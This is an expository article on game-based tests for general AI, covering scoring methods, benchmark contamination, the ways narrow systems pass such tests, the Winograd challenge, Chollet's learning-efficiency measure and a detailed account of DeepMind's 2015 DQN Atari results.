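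That year's tests also showed that a single good score can be misleading. A sample deep-learning program scored 61.5 on one hidden level, which closely resembled a level it had practised, but −1 and 0.3 on the same game's other two hidden levels.

### Choosing the games

In *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?*, Julian Togelius (2016), who had worked on the 2011 proposal and helped design the competition's language, set out three criteria for choosing games. He wrote that the games should be good, because much of the fun of a well-designed game comes from learning it. They should require a broad range of skills, including perception, timing and coordination as well as reasoning. Most importantly, there should be many of them, preferably unknown to the AI's developers.

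Random games would often fail the first criterion. Atari games easily meet it, but they are no longer unknown. The table compares the two video-game platforms with Stanford's General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005 and mostly uses board games.

| Platform | Help a human player wouldn't get | Are the games new to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | The complete rules in formal logic, which a program can use to simulate the game | Yes, though some are variations on old games |
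| Arcade Learning Environment | The score as a separate signal, and a simulator if the researchers allow it | Only if researchers follow the tuning rule |
| General Video Game AI, planning track | A list of labelled objects and a simulator | Yes |

Togelius preferred the General Video Game AI competition for its variety and secret games, though he admitted he was biased. He accepted that none of the three tested language, understanding of stories or emotional reasoning.

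### Beating half of the human players

Lehman and Miikkulainen proposed extending the Atari approach to other computers and consoles, combining the secrecy of the competition with the restricted view of the Atari platform. Organisers would choose a diverse set of games, partly at random, from this much larger library and would not announce the selection. A program would receive only the picture and sound, use simulated versions of the normal controls, and perhaps be limited to human reaction times.

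This would allow a much wider test than arcade games alone. Text adventures require language, role-playing games involve scripted social situations, and trivia games require knowledge or the ability to acquire it. Lehman and Miikkulainen would even include computerised exams and intelligence tests as games. They thought a large, varied library would make it impractical to write a solution for every game.

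For scoring, they suggested ranking the players in each game and averaging each player's ranks. A machine reaches human level if its average rank is better than that of half the people who played the same games. The example below uses invented scores for one machine and four people, with the rank in each game in brackets.

| Player | Shooter (points) | Puzzle (levels solved) | Race (seconds) | Average rank |
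|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4,000 (2) | 9 (1) | 70 (1) | 1.33 |
| Ben | 3,000 (3) | 8 (2) | 80 (2) | 2.33 |
| Machine | 90,000 (1) | 3 (4) | 95 (4) | 3.00 |
| Chloe | 2,500 (4) | 5 (3) | 90 (3) | 3.33 |
| Dev | 1,000 (5) | 2 (5) | 100 (5) | 5.00 |

The machine passes because it beats Chloe and Dev, half of the people. Ranking lets testers combine points, levels and seconds without deciding how many points a level is worth. It also keeps the machine's huge score in the shooter from outweighing its results in the other games, since 4,001 points would have earned the same rank.

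However, the machine passes despite coming fourth out of five in two of the three games, so average rank can hide serious weaknesses. The result also depends on who else takes part. If the testers replaced Dev with someone slightly better than Chloe at every game, the machine would beat only Chloe and fail. Lehman and Miikkulainen didn't specify how experienced the people should be or how much practice anyone should have, and the pass mark would be very different after ten minutes of practice than after ten years.

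They also worried that the full test, like the Turing test, would be too hard to guide research. They suggested starting with games for young children and adding easier contests in which programs would get some help, such as being given the score directly. They cautioned against simplifying the test too much because, as chess had shown, a narrow enough contest can be won by methods with little relevance to general intelligence.

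Researchers still need ways to combine results from games scored on different scales. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) ranks language models by converting results in ten games into comparisons between pairs of models. The method balances the games so that those with the most matches can't dominate the ranking.

### Testing language models on new games

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built something close to Lehman and Miikkulainen's test. They used a language model and human feedback to rebuild 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. They chose popular games because they argued that weighting all possible games by simplicity would favour games that nobody would want to make or play. They published ten of the rebuilt games and kept 90 private. Each of 106 people played ten games, with two minutes to learn and play each one and no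 separate practice session.

The AI models also had two minutes of game time, but the software connecting them to the game paused it every second while they chose their next moves. It also gave each model a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes. Despite this substantial help, the best model scored only 8.5 on a scale where 100 represents the median human.

That figure partly reflects the scoring method. Ying and colleagues gave each game a minimum score of 1 and took the geometric mean, which failures lower sharply. A model that matched the median person in half the games and made no progress in the rest would score 10, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 50. The real models instead made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and usually reached 10–30% of the human level in the others.

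These results are for models from around the end of 2025, such as GPT-5.2, and game-playing has improved quickly since then. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, within months, leading models went from barely being able to beat that card game to winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting. At the hardest setting, they win up to 20% of the time. But *Slay the Spire* is well known, so this is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new game.

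A test can use unfamiliar games and still require little learning. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted 118 games from the General Video Game AI platform for language models by translating the rules into plain English and drawing each scene as a map of text characters. In the standard version, the model doesn't see its earlier moves, so it can't learn from them. The test mainly measured whether a model could follow written rules and plan on a map. Gemini 3 Flash won 96% of its attempts at *Escape* but none at *Boulderdash*, where an older planning program with a simulator won 56%.

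Pausing a game also makes speed hard to judge. K.K. (2026), in *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略* ("AI model GPT-6 Astra beats *Portal* in under two hours of in-game time"), reports that the model took 23 hours and 38 minutes of real time to finish the puzzle game. A tester who counted only game time would leave out most of those hours and call the model quick.

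## How a narrow system can pass a test meant for a general one

Keeping test games secret stops developers from preparing for a particular game, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. YOLOBOT won four contests on secret games, even though it could only play small two-dimensional games in which a simulator let it try out moves first.

No test can include every task, so testers choose some and assume a machine that can do these could do many more. This assumption is usually safe for people, but a machine may do the chosen tasks by a method that works for nothing else. Passing then shows only that it can do those tasks.

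A narrow system can pass a test meant for a general one in at least five ways. Developers can write a routine for each task, train the system on a family of similar tasks, or train it on the test questions themselves, perhaps by accident. The system can search through a huge number of possibilities. Or people can work out the hard part beforehand and build in the answer.

### A routine for each task

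Adams and colleagues warned that the obvious risk of any AGI test made up of a long list of tasks is a "big switch statement", a program that runs separate code for each task. The name comes from a command in many programming languages that runs different code depending on the value it receives.

Several programs in the General Video Game AI contest switch between methods to suit the game. YOLOBOT's first choice depends on whether the game involves chance. If the same moves always lead to the same result, a program can plan a long sequence and rely on it. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, YOLOBOT therefore starts with a search that follows the most promising sequences first. If it finds that the game involves chance, it changes to a method based on random trial games.

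*Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) describes a simple way to tell the two kinds of game apart. The program generates five random sequences of five moves and plays each three times in copies of the game. If the same sequence ever produces different results, or if the game contains other characters, the program treats the game as one of chance. Many contestants used a similar check to choose between algorithms. Another program had seven controllers and predicted from a game's features which would do best. It outperformed the winners of the 2014 and 2015 contests, according to *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019).

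Each of these routines handles many games, so they are much broader than the ones Adams and colleagues had in mind. But people wrote all of them, and a program with seven controllers can't write another if none of them works.

Random sampling is a good defence against a program that switches between narrow routines. Suppose the program's routines cover 80% of the games testers might choose. It has an 80% chance of handling one randomly chosen game, but only about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of handling all of 20. For a 50% chance of handling all 20, it would need routines for nearly 97% of the games.

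That defence depends on the pass mark. If 15 games out of 20 are enough, the same program passes about 80% of the time. But testers can't insist on all 20, because a generally intelligent player who succeeds at 95% of games would pass only about 36% of the time.

### A whole family of tasks

Developers can prepare a system for a test if they know what kind of task to expect, even if they don't know the exact tasks. In 2019 François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, meant to make preparation impossible. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the official scores come from puzzles the organisers keep private.

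Yet systems can still prepare for the whole family of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry relied heavily on artificially generated training data and scored 24%. A prize-winning paper described a network with no general training and only 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. The network scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on the harder ones.

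These systems do generalise within one family of grid puzzles. They can work out a correct rule that nobody showed them from three examples, which a lookup table can't do. But a tiny network trained only on grids can't read a sentence or plan a journey, so a score of 45% on a test of abstract reasoning doesn't mean it has nearly half of a general ability.

Large commercial models may have gained from similar familiarity. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they sent it the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The researchers took this as strong evidence that its training data contained plenty of ARC material.

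Gemini could benefit without having seen the private puzzles. If they closely resemble the public ones, a model can become too well adapted to both, so hiding the private puzzles gives less protection than it seems to. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether this adaptation was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores.

### Questions already in the training data

Sometimes a model's training data includes the test questions. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix bugs taken from public software projects, and checks their code with automatic tests. The original programmers' fixes are also public, and developers often train models on the same projects.

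OpenAI helped create the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated". Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The models had therefore seen at least part of the test in training, though they may not have copied their other answers.

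OpenAI also checked 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working code. The best model was failing about 19% of the benchmark, so a strong programmer who had never seen the tasks might be unable to score much higher. A model could exceed that programmer's score partly by remembering which repairs the tests accept, so near the top of the scale a better score might even be a sign of leaked answers.

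OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. In a later post, OpenAI reported that the share of its public tasks that leading models passed had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models have become much better at programming, which probably explains much of the rise. But these tasks also come from existing software projects, and the scores alone don't show how much of the rise comes from familiarity with those projects.

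### Searching instead of understanding

Chess is the standard example of brute force. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, requires considering about 1.8 billion sequences (35^6). No person could do this, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second and skipped many lines that couldn't affect its choice. Its engineers supplied some chess knowledge, which it needed to judge the positions it reached.

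Brute-force search let machines play chess without noticing patterns, making plans or guessing what an opponent intends. People rely on these abilities when they play, so it was natural to think that a machine would need them too.

Brute force only works when a machine can quickly and exactly determine what each move would lead to. This is easy in chess, because the rules are short and fixed, and in a video game with a simulator, but not in a stranger's kitchen, where a robot can't pour the coffee a million times to see which way works best. Testers can therefore make brute force much harder by withholding the simulator and limiting the number of attempts.

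### Letting people do the hard part

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) presents a program with only about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012) returned to the program after a psychologist doubted that anyone would soon try to build a machine that could do well on such tests.

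A program that small has very little room for general ability. IQ tests use a limited number of question types, such as continuing a series or finding the odd one out. People who have studied those types can describe a method for each, so they do much of the thinking before the program receives a question. People also supplied the persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test, although the model already had broad abilities of its own.

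A few puzzles on an IQ test can give some indication of how a person would do on tasks outside the test, because people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern more than a century ago. In one of his comparisons, the average correlation between tests was 0.47 for people of normal ability and 0.78 for people of low ability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

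Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, checked whether the same was true of game-playing programs. He analysed how 23 programs from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition performed in 49 games, each with five levels. The average correlation between levels was 0.106. With a correlation that weak, a program's result on one level accounts for only about 1% of the variation in results on another. He concluded that the best programs were not really general-purpose players.

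This was a small group of programs, and most of them planned with a simulator. Modern language models may show a much stronger correlation, since the same training improves many skills at once. Still, testers have to check that a machine's abilities are correlated before they interpret its IQ score as they would a person's. Hernández-Orallo also warns that a system can raise its average by specialising in one "bucket" of tasks without improving at the rest.

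### The Winograd schemas

Sometimes nobody foresees the shortcut, even when a test's designers have thought hard about cheating. Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. It was supposed to require common sense. One of his examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine must say what is too large. If "large" is changed to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

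The pairs protected against guesswork. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word will average 50%. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, for instance, will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other. Levesque also excluded pairs in which one answer was impossible or in which two words often appear together. He rejected a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" are closely associated.

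In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to build or promote the test, describe its only contest, held in 2016. Six systems tried a first round of 60 pronoun problems, which were unpaired but meant to be about as hard as the test's matched pairs. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

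Language models succeeded soon afterwards. They learn by predicting words in enormous amounts of text, and developers can then train them further on similar pronoun problems. One model scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another scored 90.1% that November. As part of the project that produced the second result, researchers also collected about 44,000 similar problems from paid online workers.

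Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easier than intended because simple word associations could solve them. For example, a roof is something people repair, while a fallen tree is something they remove. But a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these flaws can't explain a score of 90%. Researchers later attributed the high scores to lenient scoring and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text as well. When they corrected for these problems, the models did significantly worse.

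Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but didn't adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. They also thought the sentences covered too little everyday knowledge. For instance, only one dealt with what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any required practical knowledge of a craft such as knitting.

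They recommended looser tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. These are harder to mark, and they admitted that if they had required machines to explain their answers, they would probably have ended up writing about how hard explanations are to judge.

These doubts about whether language models have common sense are several years old, and today's models are far better at explaining their answers and following new instructions. But the challenge is still a poor test of common sense, because models passed it in 2019, when many that chose the right answer couldn't pick out the right explanation.

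### Chollet's answer: measure the learning

In 2019, Chollet responded to these problems by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. A system's skill depends heavily on its priors, meaning the knowledge built into it, and on its experience, which includes its training data. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle competitions, says that with unlimited amounts of either, developers can give a system enough skill to hide how poorly it generalises.

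In very simplified form, Chollet's measure divides the difficulty of the new situations a system can handle by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, then averages the result over a stated range of tasks. In an invented example, two programs learn a card game equally well and can handle equally difficult new situations. Both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but the first uses 900 units of practice and the second uses 100. The second is therefore five times as efficient (1,000 divided by 200), so programs with the same skill could get very different scores.

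This deals with most of the shortcuts. A switch has its skills built in, so they count as priors. A model trained on a family of puzzles, or on the answers, owes its score to experience. The 960-line program got its methods from its creators. Deep Blue started with the rules, a search method and its engineers' chess knowledge, so it had hardly anything left to learn.

Measuring priors and experience is harder. Chollet defined them using algorithmic information theory, the same mathematics that makes universal intelligence impossible to calculate exactly. Even a rough estimate would require knowing what a model had trained on, which companies rarely publish. It's also unclear how to count what evolution has given people. Chollet's puzzles partly avoid these problems by requiring only basic ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and counting. But Gemini's colour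 names suggest that extra knowledge can still help a system solve puzzles that don't require it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. An elderly judge who learns new software slowly may still reason brilliantly about a difficult case. Employers usually care more about what a system can do than about how much data it needed. ARC Prize accepts that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence.

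### How much a pass should change our minds

How much a pass proves also depends on how common general systems are among those tested. If 100 of 1,000 systems are general and 90% of those 100 pass, 90 general systems pass. If 30% of the 900 narrow systems also pass, they add 270 more. Only 90 of the 360 systems that passed would then be general, so a pass would raise the probability that a system is general from 10% to 25%.

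If only 1% of narrow systems pass, they add 9 passes. Then 90 of the 99 systems that pass are general, so a system that passes has about a 91% chance of being general. These inputs are all illustrative, since nobody knows what share of systems is general or how often narrow ones would pass. But they show that making a test harder for narrow systems can matter far more than making it easier for general ones. Even if every general system passed, the probability in the first example would rise only from 25% to about 27%.

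Testers can make narrow systems less likely to pass by including more tasks in the test. The table uses invented success rates of 95% per game for a general system and 80% for a narrow one. It sets the pass mark at 90% of the games and assumes that 10% of the systems tested are general.

| Random games in the test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is general |
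|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 38% | 21% |
| 20 | 92% | 21% | 33% |
| 50 | 96% | 5% | 69% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.6% | 95% |

This supports random sampling from a large library of games, as Lehman and Miikkulainen proposed. A hundred games can expose a narrow system that ten would miss. However, more games only show more accurately how a system does on that library. If a narrow system covered 95% of the library, it would pass as often as the general one, however many games the testers used. To distinguish the two, they would have to add different kinds of task.

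### When a collection of specialists might be general

Adams and colleagues answered their own warning by pointing out that many of the abilities on their list involve learning and generalising. A switch that handled those tasks would therefore have to choose among programs that could themselves learn a great deal. If one program can learn any board game and another any language, it begins to seem unfair to call the whole system narrow.

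A narrow system that passes by using separate routines for different tasks could still have trouble applying what it learned in one routine to another. A person who learns about bluffing in poker, by contrast, may recognise it in a business negotiation. Testers could teach the system something in one kind of task and check whether it helps in a different kind.

Another reply is that people may be partly built this way too. Adams and colleagues note that some may think a big switch statement is a good approximation of human intelligence, and they don't rule it out. The brain does have areas that specialise in functions such as vision and speech. But people regularly learn skills that evolution can't have prepared them for, such as driving a car, without anyone adding a new part to their brains. So whether a system can build a new part when the old ones fail matters more than whether it consists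 of specialised parts.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a practical reason to care about the difference between narrow and general systems. It points out that narrow AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign for each new task, so a system that could learn new jobs with less engineering would make it much cheaper to replace human workers. The paper is about the dangers of AGI and how to respond to them, not how to test for it, and it refers to the roadmap only as background. It separates narrow AI from AGI only for simplicity and doesn't assume that the real boundary is so clear.

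### The charge of moving the goalposts

A critic could fairly ask what evidence would satisfy testers, since no machine can succeed if they can dismiss every pass as a trick. People once thought chess required deep intelligence, but changed their minds after a machine won. The designers of the Winograd challenge expected great things of any system that solved it, then decided it had been a poor test.

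Some objections to the challenge came before any machine had passed it, so they weren't excuses made after the fact. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of the organisers that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques without solving the problem of understanding. In April the language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

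Chollet has proposed a point at which testers would stop raising the bar. He says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Under this standard, testers can't fail a machine for being unable to do something that most people can't do either. ARC-AGI-2 applies the standard by including only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved.

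This rule still leaves room for endless argument. Nobody can prove that no such task exists, only that people have looked and haven't found one. A machine might also surpass us at almost everything yet fail at something people find easy because of their bodies or senses. A test that failed the machine for that reason would repeat the mistake of the philosophers in French's parable, whose test rejected helicopters because they aren't seagulls.

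Testers can further protect themselves by saying in advance what a pass would mean. At a conference in 2012, the AI researcher Craig Boutilier asked the Winograd organisers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. If the answer is no, testers should say what else they would need to see, and say it before anyone enters a machine. If the answer is yes and a machine passes, they should accept the result unless they can identify the shortcut it used and show that the machine fails without it.

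## The 2015 Atari result

In February 2015 *Nature* published a paper by Volodymyr Mnih and 18 colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, about a program that had learned to play 49 Atari games. They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih's colleagues included Shane Legg, who had helped to define intelligence as success in many environments, and Marc Bellemare, who had helped to build the Atari platform. DQN seemed to have come close to passing the roadmap's video-game test, but whether it did depends on how it learned, what input it received and what it could do after training.

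### Learning from points

DQN uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. In an Atari game, rewards come from changes in the score, often after a delay. For example, a shot in *Space Invaders* takes time to reach its target, and by then the player has pressed several other buttons.

The program handles delayed rewards by estimating a Q-value for each possible action. This is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. In this total, DQN multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. A step lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second. A point 100 steps (nearly seven seconds) away is worth about 0.37 of a point now, and a point a minute away is worth about a ten-thousandth.

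In one *Pong* rally, DQN's Q-values for all actions were about 0.7 while the ball was still far from its paddle. When the ball came close, the Q-value for "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would miss the ball and lose a point, but the Q-value for "up" stayed high.

At first the estimates are worthless. DQN improves them with Q-learning, a method from 1989 that changes one estimate after each step:

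Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The current situation, which for DQN is the last few screens |
| a | The action the program takes |
| r | The reward it receives |
| s′ | The situation that follows |
| max Q(s′, a′) | The highest Q-value of any action a′ available in the new situation |
| γ | The discount for each step of delay, 0.99 |
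| α | The learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves each time |

Suppose the program's estimate of the value of "left" is 5. It moves left and scores a point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 6. This suggests a value for "left" of 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, which is 1.94 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.194. Over many steps, value spreads backwards from a reward to the action just before it, then to the one before that.

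DQN usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. If it always did so, it might never discover a better action, so it begins by acting at random and reduces the share of random actions to 10% over its first million steps.

### From the screen to Q-values

For a very small game, a program could keep every Q-value in a table. That is impossible for an Atari game, because the console's 128 bytes of memory can be in about 10^308 different states. The program instead needs a formula that gives sensible values for screens it has never seen, and DQN uses a neural network as that formula.

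*DQN and Atari Games*, a lecture at Duke University (Parr, 2025), describes a backgammon program that had already combined reinforcement learning with a neural network in 1992. After a million games against itself, and with some carefully chosen features added by its creator, it played about as well as the best people. Many researchers spent the next 20 years trying to repeat this success in other domains, but their programs often learned bad strategies or their networks' weights grew without limit. Most researchers went back to simpler linear formulas, which depended on people to work out which features of a game mattered.

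*Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of University of Texas at Austin slides on the paper, describes how DeepMind first simplified the picture. The program combines each frame with the one before, because some Atari objects flicker and appear only in every other frame. It then removes the colour, shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images, because a single image can't show whether a ball is moving up or down.

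The stack goes into a convolutional network, a type widely used to recognise photographs. The network receives no description of objects such as balls or spaceships. It slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2022) explains that each filter uses the same weights everywhere, so one that has learned to detect a vertical edge in one corner will detect it in the others too. DQN has three layers of filters, with 32 in the first and 64 in each of the others. Another layer condenses their output to 512 numbers, and the last gives one Q-value for each action. A network for a game that uses all 18 joystick actions has about 1.7 million adjustable weights.

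### Replay and the frozen copy

Connecting Q-learning to a large network tends to fail for two reasons, and DeepMind addressed each with a separate technique.

Consecutive screens are nearly identical, which is a problem for a network that learns from them in order. If the ball in *Breakout* stays on the left for several seconds, the network will adjust to balls on the left and may get worse at handling balls on the right. To reduce this problem, DQN uses **experience replay**. It stores its last million steps, about 18 hours of play, and after every four new steps it learns from 32 stored steps chosen at random. It therefore trains on a mix of old and recent situations and uses each step about eight times on average.

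The other problem is that the network's targets depend partly on its own estimates. Raising the estimated value of one screen usually raises the value of the next, which looks almost the same, and this raises the target again, so the estimates can keep climbing. DQN therefore calculates targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the **target network**. The targets stay fixed while the main network learns, and the program makes a new copy every 10,000 steps.

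With both techniques, the rule for changing the network's weights is:

Δw = α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w)] × ∇Q(s, a; w)

Here w stands for the weights of the main network, w⁻ for those of the frozen copy and Δw for the change to w. The last term, ∇Q, measures how much the Q-value would change if each weight changed slightly. The program uses it to make the largest adjustments to the weights that affect the estimate most. If the game ends on that step, there is no next screen, so the target is just r.

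DeepMind tested the two techniques by removing them. It ran each version on five games for a fifth of the normal training time and recorded the best average score. It also replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer while keeping both techniques. The scores in the table come from Brunskill's lecture.

| Game | Both techniques | No target network | No replay | Neither | Both, with a linear layer |
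|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006 | 831 | 141 | 29 | 62 |
| *River Raid* | 7,447 | 4,102 | 2,868 | 1,453 | 2,345 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 275 | 656 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 | 301 |

Without replay, the *Breakout* score fell by 97%. Removing replay lowered scores more than removing the target network in four of the games, but slightly less in *Seaquest*. The two techniques achieved little without a network that could interpret the screen, as the last column shows.

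Brunskill concludes from the last two columns that using a deep network alone sometimes made performance worse. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the linear version had replay and a target network while the deep one had neither.

### Forty-nine games from scratch

In the main experiment, DeepMind used the same network design, algorithm and settings for all 49 games. But it trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so what DQN learned in one game could not help it in another.

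Each network trained for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) puts this at about 924 hours, or 38 days, of game time. Together, the 49 networks played for more than five years. DeepMind compared them with a professional games tester who had about two hours to practise each game and had probably played some of them before.

In the test, DQN played for up to five minutes at a time, and DeepMind averaged its scores over 30 attempts. The program waited a random number of steps, up to 30, before playing, so that it didn't always start at the same moment. It also took a random action 5% of the time.

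Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in DeepMind's own announcement, *From Pixels to Actions*, that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. They also described how it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall in *Breakout*, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and knocked out bricks from the back. DQN's estimates of its future reward rose from about 17 to 21 just before it broke through and collected the points, because it had learned to value a position by the rewards that usually followed.

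### The human-normalised score

A hundred points is a lot in one Atari game and almost nothing in another. To compare games, DeepMind rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0% and the human tester as 100%:

Human-normalised score = 100 × (DQN score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points, which is 1,327% of the tester's margin of 30.1. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores an underground maze, DQN and random play both scored 0 and the tester scored 4,366.7, so DQN gets 0%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up from DeepMind, lists the scores for every game, including those below.

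| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| *Space Invaders* | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 1,027 | 25,763 | 19,950 | 77% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| *Frostbite* | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

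DeepMind counted a score of 75% as comparable to the tester's, and DQN reached this in 29 games. Science News' *Artificial intelligence conquers Space Invaders, Pong, Q\*bert* reported the threshold correctly, but some other coverage said that DQN had beaten people in 29 games, when it had equalled or beaten the tester in 23. With a threshold of 50%, it would have passed in 37. These counts all compare DQN with one person, so a better or worse tester would have changed them.

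Very high percentages can also be misleading. The tester scored only 6% more than random play in *Video Pinball*, so the formula divides by a small difference and gives DQN a huge percentage. *Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout* contribute nearly half of the sum of the percentages for all 49 games, which pulls the mean up to 241%. The median, 93.5%, is a much better summary of how DQN did in a typical game.

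The method fails on *Montezuma's Revenge* because the program starts by acting at random, and random play scored nothing. The reward is zero and the estimate for the next screen is about zero, so the updates don't favour any action. More training time helps only if the program happens to score some points. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still tests a new program on this game, as one of ten in which progress has historically been slow.

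Some of DQN's other failures came from a flaw that was easier to fix. The update rule uses the highest estimate for the next screen, which often happens to be too high. If 18 actions are all worth zero, and each estimate is wrong by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest will average about 0.89. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* found such overestimates in all 49 games. Its correction raised the score in *Asterix* from 70% to 180% and the median from 93.5% to 114.7%, but the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at zero.

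### Had DQN memorised the games?

Like the Brute, DQN could in principle have memorised winning sequences of moves. The short random wait before each attempt only modestly protects against this.

Evidence on this point is mixed. When Machado and colleagues made the console randomly repeat actions, DQN's score in *Beam Rider* fell by only 3%, from 4,687 to 4,552, while the Brute's fell by 62%. But when researchers started DQN from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play in each game, its median score fell to 47.5%, and it reached 75% in only 19 of the 49 games.

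The second test lasted up to 30 minutes instead of five and used new human scores, so the two medians aren't strictly comparable. In *Video Pinball*, the human scored lower than random play, which makes the human-normalised score meaningless. Still, DQN seems to have learned to respond to the screen, and its responses worked best in situations it often reached. *JAXtari* (2026) notes that game-playing programs can still score highly in a fixed game but fail after small changes to it.

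### DQN and the roadmap's rules

DeepMind wasn't entering the roadmap's test, but its experiment was similar enough to judge by the same rules.

| What the roadmap asked for | Verdict on DQN |
|---|---|
| An interface of picture, sound and controller only | Mostly met |
| Some games unknown to the developers | Not met |
| The score converted into a uniform reward | Met |
| A wide range of games, from *Pong* to *Half-Life* | Met only at the simple end |
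| A record of how long learning took | Met, but learning was very slow |

DQN worked from the screen alone, without sound or colour, so in some ways it received less information than the roadmap allowed. But DeepMind told it which actions each game used. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that DQN's training treated a lost life as the end of the game. This can teach a program to avoid dying, and the paper counts the information about lives as game-specific knowledge. Stricter experiments now withhold that information and make all 18 actions available in every game.

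**Unknown games.** DQN didn't meet this rule, because DeepMind's researchers could look at all 49 games beforehand. They chose their settings through an informal search on five of them: *Pong*, *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider*. Bellemare and colleagues used a similar procedure and also tuned on five games. DQN reached 75% in four of its five tuning games and in 25 of the other 44, or 57%. Five games are too few to show that tuning caused the difference, and success in 25 other games is good evidence that the settings weren't specific to the five.

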